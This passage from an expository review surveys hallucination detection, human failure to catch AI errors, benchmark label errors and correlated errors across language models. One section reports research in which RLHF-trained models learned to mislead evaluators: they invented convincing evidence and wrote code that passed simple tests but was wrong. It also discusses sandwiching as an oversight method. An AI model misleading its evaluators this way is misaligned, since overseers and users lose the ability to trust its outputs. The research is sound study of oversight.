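*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 measures of uncertainty on four tasks: answering short factual questions, writing long factual passages, responding to questions about things that don't exist, and working from a supplied document. It used three older models, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, because human annotations of the document task were available for them.

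None of the 46 measures was reliable on every task. Most worked moderately well or better on short factual questions, but most were close to chance on the document task. That task counts a statement as an error if the document doesn't support it, even if the statement is true. A model may be rightly certain of a true fact it added from memory, so some of these failures don't show that the measures miss falsehoods.

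An uncertainty measure's rank on one task was a poor guide to its rank on another. Agnimo and colleagues compared rankings for the same model across different tasks and found an average Kendall's $\tau$ of only 0.09 to 0.13, where 1 means identical rankings and around 0 means unrelated ones. For the 13-billion-parameter model on the document task, counting the tokens in a response gave an AUC of 0.75, better than any of the 46 measures. The model's longest responses contained errors 85% of the time, compared with 27% for its shortest.

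A developer could choose an uncertainty measure by testing several on labelled examples of the intended task. This would identify the measure that best catches the kinds of error already in those examples. If the labellers had accepted a false answer as true, the test would penalise a measure that flagged it.

### Rewarding a model for abstaining

Training can also encourage a model to guess when it is uncertain. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) attributes part of the problem to tests that mark answers only as right or wrong. If a right answer gets one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" gets zero, a model with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. Reinforcement learning that encourages models to express uncertainty reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

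Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses three points. If a model is right with probability $p$, its expected score from answering is $p - 3(1-p)$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 75%. The penalty therefore favors abstaining when confidence is low. But if a model gives 1843 a probability of 99%, the expected score for that answer is 0.96 points by the model's own estimate, so the scoring still favors answering.

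Cheang and colleagues saw a similar limit when they trained Llama 3 8B to decline questions it had got wrong. After training on unassociated errors, the model declined 82% of new questions of that type, but also 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions of that type.

Entropy can be harder to interpret when models abstain more often. Mason and Anand point out that models trained to decline unanswerable questions output "I don't know" with low entropy, just as they do confident correct answers. A program that checks only the entropy can't tell the two apart, although a person reading the reply can.

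## Errors that users and experts do not notice

Even when a model's answer gives no usable sign of doubt, a user who knows the subject well can spot an error at once. Anyone else needs a reason to check and a source that didn't get its information from the same place as the model. The person who asked about the Treaty of Nanking had none of these advantages, since their own memory was wrong, the answer looked normal and the web page seemed to confirm it.

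### What readers can tell from an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judge a model's answers from the text alone. The researchers showed each participant 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The questions came from TriviaQA and from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Most participants had no specialist knowledge, and the researchers told those who got the trivia questions not to look anything up.

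When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, their ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than guessing (AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60). The models' own confidence, which participants couldn't see, did this better (AUC of 0.75 to 0.78), so it gave useful information about errors that the explanations didn't convey. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

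On the exam questions, participants also chose their own answers after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. Where they disagreed, the model was right on 39% of the questions, compared with about half overall, so they were more likely to disagree when the model was wrong. But the answers they chose instead were right only 33% of the time.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked at explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when confidence was low. People judged these more accurately. This remedy can't help when the model is confident and wrong, because the matching wording would be "I am sure". The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all much weaker than those of late 2026.

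### Reasons to check

Most people know that AI systems make mistakes, and many say they check. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Of the 890 who gave a usable description of their habits, 75% said they checked results at least sometimes, and 25% mentioned comparing them with other sources. These figures are self-reported, and the researchers in the *GhostCite* survey who pasted in references without checking them presumably knew they should check.

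About 11% of respondents said they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted what they already knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who follow this rule may skip the check when the only errors are hard to spot. One respondent always checked except on subjects they felt confident they knew. This saves time and works well for people who can tell which subjects they know.

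### How well people judge their own knowledge

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* that people who do badly at something often can't tell. They tested students on humour, grammar and logic, and asked them to guess what percentage of other students they had beaten. Students in the bottom quarter had beaten 12% on average but guessed 62%. Kruger and Dunning thought this happened because writing a grammatical sentence takes the same skill as recognising one, so people without that skill make mistakes they can't see.

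Critics replied that statistics alone could produce much of this gap. Suppose every student guesses that they are at the 62nd percentile, whatever their score. The bottom quarter, whose true average is the 12.5th percentile, will overestimate by about 50 points, and the top quarter will underestimate by about 25. The graph will look much like the Dunning-Kruger graph, even though no student has more insight than another. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made a related objection in 2002, combining regression to the mean with people's tendency to think themselves above average. In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared the measured and self-estimated intelligence of 929 people without sorting them into quarters. They found little sign that low scorers judged themselves less accurately than anyone else.

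Dunning and other colleagues had answered the earlier criticism in 2008. They corrected for the unreliability of the tests, which causes regression to the mean, and most of the overestimate remained. In the original paper, a short lesson in logic also led the weakest students to rate their earlier performance more accurately, which regression doesn't easily explain. In 2021 Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths repeated the grammar and logic studies with much larger samples and compared several statistical models of the results. In the best model, low performers were worse at telling whether their answers were right.

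The effect is probably real but smaller than the original graph suggests. The critics' explanation also implies that people judge themselves poorly, so the dispute matters less for language models than it might seem. Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan combined 22 meta-analyses in 2014 and found an average correlation of only 0.29 between people's assessments of their abilities and their measured performance. None of this research involved AI, but it suggests that people who check a model's answers only on subjects they feel unsure about will miss many errors.

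### Lacking the concept

People can't rate their knowledge of something they have no concept of. Psychologists call the lack of a concept hypocognition, which is close to what economists call unawareness. In Scientific American's *Unknown Unknowns*, the psychologists Kaidi Wu and David Dunning describe how the merchant Frederic Tudor shipped ice from Massachusetts to Martinique in 1806. People there had never had a cold drink or eaten ice cream, so they saw no use for the ice, and it melted unsold. The lack of anywhere to store ice must also have hurt sales, so the story is a useful illustration of hypocognition but weaker evidence of its effects.

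Wu and Dunning also say that a third of people with type 2 diabetes are hypocognitive of the illness. These people notice blurred vision, a dry mouth and frequent urination, but don't connect them. Many have surely heard of diabetes but don't suspect that they have it, so their problem is closer to not knowing what to ask than to lacking the concept. A chatbot could easily suggest diabetes to someone who listed all three symptoms, but a person who sees no connection between them may ask only about eye drops.

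Experts are prone to the opposite mistake, applying a familiar concept where it doesn't belong. Wu and Dunning call this hypercognition. For example, a heart specialist is more likely than other doctors to diagnose heart disease. An expert may therefore accept a model's wrong answer because it fits their speciality.

### Professionals who accept wrong answers

Experiments with doctors show that relevant knowledge is often not enough to catch errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one dealt with all four. In a survey afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

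Training in AI doesn't prevent such mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three faulty cases, it averaged about 28 points on those cases.

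Experience helps people notice errors somewhat. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

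Both studies compare wrong advice with right advice, so the differences they report combine the harm from wrong advice with the benefit from right advice. A group with no advice would help separate the two effects, and *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) included one. In that study, 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 real cases, and most of them also received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The researchers did not plant errors in the advice because GPT-4 already made enough mistakes.

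When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation gave the same wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning did so 30% of the time, but the rate was 63% to 80% among those who saw a ranked list of five possibilities and could have followed the one at the top. Radiologists who see a list may assume that somebody has already weighed the alternatives. The cases were difficult, so some of these radiologists might have made the same mistake without help.

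In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists accepted a model's wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw its step-by-step reasoning as when they saw only the diagnosis. This casts doubt on the study's conclusion that explanations help doctors find and correct the model's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did score 12.2 points higher than those without AI, but the model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage was no longer significant in cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong.

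A warning about a specific case can give doctors a reason to check. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The traffic light can help only if the other models don't make the same error.

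### Errors of omission

Reviewers find it particularly hard to notice that something is missing. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's judgments of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in the judgments. The experts caught 51% of the false positives, where a judgment reported something that wasn't in the video, but only 40% of the false negatives, where it left out something that was. AI reviewers have similar trouble. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, and the seven that no system caught were all omissions.

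*For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from speech, gives the likely reason, which is that readers can correct what is on the page but have to work out for themselves what is absent. People can catch many errors when they have an independent source. The same paper reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone reviewing such a note can compare it with the recording or their memory of the conversation, but someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar medicine has no such record.

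An answer can mislead by omission even when every sentence is true, so a user who checks each sentence would find nothing wrong. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined the decisions people made after talking to an AI shopping assistant. Training on human feedback nearly doubled the harm from paltering, the use of selective truths to create a false impression, and made it the most damaging tactic studied.

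### Answers trained to win approval

Training itself may make errors harder to notice. If people reward the answers they believe are right, a convincing wrong answer gets the same reward as a correct one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train models on human ratings.) They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs.

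For the passages, the reward came from an automatic scorer trained to imitate human judgments. One version imitated judgments of similar arguments, and the other imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, the reward depended only on passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually check code with a few simple tests. The team then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language, and paid them more for correct verdicts. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge a program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

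| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more accurate after training. The evaluators made at least as much effort, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote more tests. The trained models invented more convincing evidence about the passages, and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed the full set of tests. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less often.

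Three minutes isn't long enough to read a 5,000-token passage carefully, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. People with more time would presumably do better, but most users don't spend even three minutes checking an answer.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) extends this concern to research done by AI systems. If human reviewers consistently miss certain mistakes, training on their verdicts will leave those mistakes in place, and later human review is unlikely to catch them. For example, suppose a model makes 100 errors, and reviewers catch 60 and miss 40. If training removes 50 of the errors they catch and none of those they miss, 50 remain, including the 40 that reviewers miss. The model has improved overall, but reviewers now catch only 20% of its errors, down from 60%. The results from Wen and colleagues are worse than this example, because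 accuracy barely changed while people accepted more of the wrong answers.

### Sandwiching

Researchers could count these errors only because they had the right answers, which the evaluators lacked. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed a general version of this design in 2021, now known as sandwiching. It uses a model that is more capable in a subject than the non-experts working with it but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get correct answers with the model's help, perhaps by questioning it or asking it for arguments on both sides. They never see the experts' answers, which the researchers use afterwards to count the errors the non-experts accepted.

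Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried this in 2022 on MMLU and the collection of passages that Wen and colleagues later used. People who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than the model alone or people without it. A model and a user can therefore correct some of each other's errors.

Sandwiching can show that a method works on questions that experts can answer, but the method may not work on harder ones. Experts can settle a question partly because there is evidence that people can check. The same evidence may help the non-experts, and harder questions may lack it. The model in the experiment also knows less than the experts, whereas a more capable model might make mistakes that convince even them.

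Researchers can partly test the assumption by varying the gap in knowledge between the supervisors and the model. They could have school pupils, undergraduates and doctoral students supervise the same model and measure how quickly the share of undetected errors grows as the supervisors know less. If that share hardly grew, there would be some reason to trust the method beyond the experts' own level. Researchers could also use forecasts, which can eventually be checked against events. Neither approach would reveal an error that the experts share and no later event exposes.

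### Errors in the answer key

Experts share some errors, and many of them have ended up in benchmarks. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in the test sets of ten widely used datasets. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues rechecked by hand 5,700 questions from MMLU, a benchmark released in 2020. They estimated that 6.49% contained an error, such as a wrong answer in the key or an ambiguous question. Of the virology questions they examined, 57% had errors. Researchers had already published many MMLU scores by then. Some people in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues may have lost credit for correctly doubting a wrong answer that was marked correct in the key.

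Benchmarks meant to be very hard can have even higher error rates. Humanity's Last Exam, released in 2025, consists of questions that leading models had failed to answer. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers. The exam's organisers later estimated the rate of disagreement among experts at about 18% for a similar set of subjects.

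Selecting questions that models get wrong makes errors in the answer key more common. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong answer in the key. A model answers 80% of the other 950 correctly and never matches the wrong answers. If the organisers keep only the questions on which the model disagrees with the key, they keep 190 good questions and all 50 bad ones. The share of bad questions rises from 5% to 21%.

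If a model makes the same mistake as the experts who wrote an answer key, nobody has a reason to recheck the key, whereas a disagreement might lead someone to investigate and correct it.

### Three withdrawn preprints

New mathematical results cannot be checked against known answers. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts describing progress by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports the company's warning that results without formal proofs might contain errors. Like the author in the preface paradox, OpenAI had good reason to expect mistakes but could not say where they were.

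OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some of them to repair proofs. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he suspected there would be more errors to find.

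The withdrawal rate of about 0.4% (three of 722 manuscripts) covers only the manuscripts that OpenAI judged bad enough to withdraw within a day, so it isn't an estimate of the error rate. One mistake accounted for all three withdrawals, so a single undetected error elsewhere in the collection could also affect several results.

### What a computer-checked proof settles

A formal proof can be checked without relying on a reader's knowledge or alertness. A person or, often, an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a language that a program such as Lean can read. The program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules of logic. This rules out mistakes that referees overlook in long arguments, such as a wrong sign or a forgotten case, even if the writer and all the referees find the faulty step convincing.

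The program can't tell whether the formal statement says what its author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy $x^n + y^n = z^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Suppose someone writes it in Lean and leaves out the word "positive". The program will then accept a one-line disproof, because

$$0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$$

The disproof is valid, but it refutes a claim that Fermat never made. A sign error in a definition can have the same effect. The program will reject a proof that uses the definition incorrectly, but it does not check whether the definition describes the right thing.

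Human readers therefore still have to check the statement and the definitions behind it. This is usually far less work than checking the whole proof, and trying simple cases would soon expose the mistake about Fermat. But a reader who makes the same unstated assumption as the writer may not notice that a condition is missing.

Few questions that people ask chatbots have a formal statement. Even when part of an answer does, the program can check only what somebody has entered. For instance, it could verify the calculation of a patient's dose but miss the danger of combining that dose with another medicine that nobody entered.

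## Errors that several models share

A second model can reveal an error that neither the first model nor its user detects, but only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Companies routinely use one model to check another's work, and users can do the same by asking a second chatbot. For example, a user who has read that Britain and China signed the Treaty of Nanking in 1843 might ask another chatbot for the date. An answer of 1842 would give the user a reason to look it up, but a second answer of 1843 would make the error look confirmed and leave the user worse off than before.

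### The false agreement rate

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how often this protection fails. In their setup, two judges separately accept or reject each claim on a list. A judge can be a model's written answer or a probe of its internal activity. The false agreement rate, $FA$, is the share of the false claims that both judges accept.

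Let $E_1$ be 1 when the first judge accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects one, and define $E_2$ in the same way for the second judge. Their averages, $p_1$ and $p_2$, are the judges' error rates on false claims. The product $E_1E_2$ is 1 only when both judges accept, so its average is $FA$. The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is $FA - p_1p_2$. The correlation $\rho$ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Rearranging gives

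$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

Suppose one judge accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, they both accept 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.26, which is the average Gorbett and colleagues found for one type of probe when the two models came from different families, the rate is

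$$0.005 + 0.26 \times 0.300 \times 0.218 \approx 0.022$$

or about 2.2%, more than four times as high. It can't exceed 5%, because the judges can't jointly accept more false claims than the stricter one accepts. It could be as low as zero, if the two judges accept entirely different false claims. The lower limit rises above zero only when the error rates add up to more than 100%. For example, judges that accept 70% and 60% of false claims must both accept at least 30% of them. In general,

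$$\max(0,\ p_1 + p_2 - 1) \le FA \le \min(p_1, p_2)$$

Someone who relies on the better judge will want to know how many of its errors the other one exposes by disagreeing. In the example, the answer is 90% if the errors are independent, 56% at a correlation of 0.26, and none at the upper limit. The error rates are 10% and 5% in all three cases, so the judges' accuracy scores wouldn't show which case applies. (The same overlap distorts capture-recapture, a method of estimating how many errors remain unseen.)

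### The consistency floor

The formula needs ground truth, which a user with an unanswered question doesn't have. Researchers had already used consistency checks to find errors in single models without ground truth, since a model that accepts both a claim and its opposite must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues extended this idea to two judges.

1. Pair each claim with its complement, so that exactly one of the two is true. "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" goes with "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two".
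2. Ask each judge about the two claims separately.
3. Count the pairs on which both judges accept both claims. One claim in each pair is false, so both judges have accepted the same false claim, and nobody needs to know which one it is.
4. Divide by the number of pairs. There is one false claim per pair, so this is a share of all the false claims, and it can't be higher than $FA$.

In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two judges assess 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false. Both judges accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The false agreement rate is 10% and the consistency floor is 6%. The method misses the other 4 shared errors, called flips, in which the judges accept the false claim and reject the true one.

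In a flip, a model rejects a true claim and accepts its opposite. Suppose two models have learned that Britain and China signed a treaty in 1843, when they actually signed it earlier. Both models will reject "Britain and China signed the treaty before 1843" and accept "They signed it in 1843 or later". Two well-informed models would give the same verdicts if the treaty really dated from 1843, so no calculation from the verdicts alone can separate the two cases. The verdicts guarantee only that the rate of false agreement is no higher than the overall rate of agreement, and the two rates would be equal if the models were wrong every time they agreed.

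The floor is also lowest for the most consistent judges. Suppose developers train the two judges in the example to accept only one claim in each pair, and both judges keep the false claim in the 6 contradictory pairs. The floor falls from 6% to zero, but the false agreement rate stays at 10%. A high floor proves that two judges share errors, while a low one may mean only that they rarely contradict themselves. The proof also requires that each pair contain at least one false claim, because if both claims are true, the method will count a shared error that neither judge made.

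### Results from fifteen models

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on claims from five datasets. The claims covered simple facts, common misconceptions, the content of short passages, whether one text implies another, and whether film reviews were favourable. For each model, the researchers used both its "Yes" or "No" answers and probes of its internal activity.

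Pairs of models accepted 30.2% of false claims in their written answers, largely because many of the models tend to answer "Yes". The researchers then adjusted the threshold so that each model's answers accepted as many claims as its probe did. False agreement fell to 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for the probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate. The chance term in the formula was 5.4 percentage points for the probes and 9.3 for the answers, but the correlation term was nearly the same, at 3.7 and 4.0. Looking inside the models therefore produced better judges but not more independent ones. (The comparison favours the probes, which had learned from labelled claims.)

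On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models' adjusted answers both accepted were false, but the floor could guarantee only 2% to 11%. How much the floor detected depended heavily on the type of judge. The table shows the results for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. In the remaining false agreements, one judge accepted both claims and the other flipped.

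| Judges | False agreements the floor caught | Shared flips |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers, original threshold | 74% | 5% |
| Written answers, adjusted threshold | 33% | 29% |
| Probes trained on one claim from each pair | 20% | 50% |
| Probes trained on both claims from each pair | 5% | 73% |

Choosing a second model from another family did little to reduce false agreement. The correlation between the probes' errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. One reason is that two families had only one model each, and these rather inaccurate models appeared only in cross-family pairs. Leaving them out removed the rise but still showed no large benefit from using another family.

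The formula shows why a more accurate partner can be slightly better despite being less independent. In the earlier example, a judge with a 5% error rate had a partner with a 10% error rate and a correlation of 0.26, which gave 2.2% false agreement. A partner with a 5% error rate and a correlation of 0.36 would give 2.0%. Individual pairs in the study ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the average for cross-family pairs is a poor guide to any particular pair.

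In the same study, a detector was trained to pick out the false claims among those that both probes accepted. It had an AUC of 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on, but only about 0.65 on a new dataset, and it did worse than guessing in 67 of 428 tests on new data. Using both models' internal activity worked no better than using the better model's alone. Ordinary probes trained to tell true claims from false ones did best, with an AUC of 0.90. The detector had therefore found nothing distinctive about shared errors.

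All these models judged fixed claims with reasoning turned off. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may overlap more when one model checks text that another wrote.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Other studies have compared models on multiple-choice questions, where two models can both be wrong without giving the same answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used results from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

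Models from the same company or with the same architecture gave the same wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. These shared errors affect tests that use one model's answers as the answer key for others. Kim and colleagues found that the model supplying the key overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks the errors it shares with them as correct. It underrates more accurate models, because it marks their correct answers wrong on questions it can't answer.

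Comparing models' agreement with random choice can overstate how much their errors have in common, because people who write exam questions try to make some wrong options tempting. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) accounted for one simple cause of agreement, a preference for certain answer letters. The study compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions and calculated how often their wrong answers would match from letter preferences alone. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, or 67%, compared with an expected 31%. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar. For Claude Opus 4.7, the match rate was 50%, compared with an expected 27%, but this was based on only 12 questions, so chance could explain the difference.

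Repeating the question wouldn't have exposed most of these shared errors, because both models gave the same wrong answers on most attempts. In the main part of Ding's audit, 53 participants from a graduate course collected 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it. The more often a model repeated its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right, but the correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a science question in at least 80% of attempts, it was wrong 48% of the time. Agreement between attempts was more useful for saving computation. A program that stopped asking once the answers had settled needed 60% fewer attempts and made no more errors.

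### Facts that every model lacks

Models can also share gaps in their knowledge without giving the same wrong answers. Aijaz and colleagues mapped such gaps using 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. They asked five open models about each fact eight times each in Arabic and English. They counted a fact as known if at least 75% of a model's valid answers were right, and as unknown if fewer than 25% were.

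One paper, whose title describes ignorance as shared and knowledge as private, found that models from different families overlapped more in their unknown facts than in their known facts. The overlap, calculated as the number of facts in both models' sets divided by the number in at least one, was 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown facts and 0.16 to 0.61 for known facts.

Much of this contrast comes from the sizes of the sets. Suppose two models each lack 80% of the facts, and their gaps are independent. They both lack 64%, and at least one of them lacks 96%, so the overlap is 0.64/0.96, or 0.67. They both know 4%, and at least one knows 36%, so that overlap is only 0.11. Aijaz and colleagues calculated the overlap expected by chance for each pair of models. The unknown sets overlapped 1.1 to 1.6 times as much as chance would predict, and the known sets 5 to 12 times as much. However, the number of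 shared facts beyond chance is the same for both sets if every fact is either known or unknown. Two models that both know 1,000 more facts than chance predicts must also both lack 1,000 more.

If one model lacks an obscure fact, a second model will probably lack it too, so asking it for a second opinion is unlikely to help. The second model lacked 76% to 99% of the facts that the first lacked, which was 4 to 22 percentage points higher than the share it lacked of all the facts tested. A smaller version of the same model is even less help. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 lacked 98% of the facts that the 31-billion-parameter version lacked.

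A fact that several models lack becomes a joint unknown unknown only if their answers give no warning. The models may instead decline to answer or invent different answers, and the overlap figures don't show how often the invented answers matched. Missing facts are also fairly easy to detect from a model's internal state. In three of the models, probes could tell known facts from those the model never got right, with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.95, before the model produced any text. This agrees with the earlier evidence that probes detect missing facts much better than learned falsehoods.

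### Votes and panels

People who use three or more models often take a majority vote. The usual justification is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far a panel of models falls short of this. If nine judges have independent errors, averaging their verdicts divides the variance of the error by nine. Correlated errors cancel out less. With $k$ judges and an average correlation $\bar{\phi}$ between pairs, the variance falls only as much as it would with this many independent judges:

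$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so together they were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

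The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. They gave a unanimous verdict on 319 items, and that verdict was wrong on 29 of them.

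Kohli checked whether the models failed together because the items were also difficult for people. Difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% when items were divided more finely by difficulty. The same calculation for human annotators gave 5.8 effective judges, compared with 2.2 for the models. But that comparison favors people, because the ground truth was the majority verdict of 100 human annotators, so any mistake that most of them made was counted as correct.

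*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted those that were right.

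Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was about 75%, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that it doesn't help is too strong. They knew which model was best because they had the answer key. A lawyer without one might reasonably prefer the vote to a model picked at random.

### Why correlations between pairs are not enough

A low correlation between each pair of models doesn't guarantee that a larger group will work well. Take three models that answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Each is wrong on 20, and each pair is wrong together on 10. These numbers fit two quite different situations:

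- All three models are wrong on the same 10 questions, and each is also wrong alone on 10 others. A majority vote is right on 90 questions. No method of choosing among the models' answers can do better, because on the other 10 there is no right answer to choose.
- The three pairs share errors on three separate sets of 10 questions. Some model is right on every question, so a perfect method of choosing would get all 100. But two models are wrong on 30 questions, so the majority vote is right on only 70, which is worse than any of the models alone.

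Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that if every model is wrong on a share $\beta$ of questions, no vote or other method of selecting one of their answers can be right on more than $1 - \beta$. With three or more models, the correlations between pairs don't determine $\beta$.

Chen measured $\beta$ for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models were wrong on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. On graduate-level science, every model failed on 12.7% of questions when they had to write their own answers, a much higher share than when the same questions offered options. Guessing partly explains the difference, since with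 67 models and four options, at least one model will usually guess correctly. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide gaps that every model shares.

Even when some model is right, a user has to work out which one. In a smaller test with 15 models, the best model answered 92.3% of questions correctly. Choosing a correct model whenever there was one would have raised that to 96.7%. Chen trained several programs to predict from the question which model to ask. The most successful achieved only 9% of that gain, and others did worse than always asking the best model.

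### Why models fail together

Models probably share errors because developers train them on much of the same text. Fukui (2026) argues this in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, based on a study of writing systems. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek answered ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 scripts, such as whether people write it from right to left. All four models got 172 of these questions wrong. Their individual error rates were about 18% to 26%, so if their errors were independent, all four would have been wrong on only about five. The companies compete and use different designs, so Fukui attributes the shared errors to stereotypes in their common training text, such as the idea that unfamiliar scripts are ancient, pictorial or sacred.

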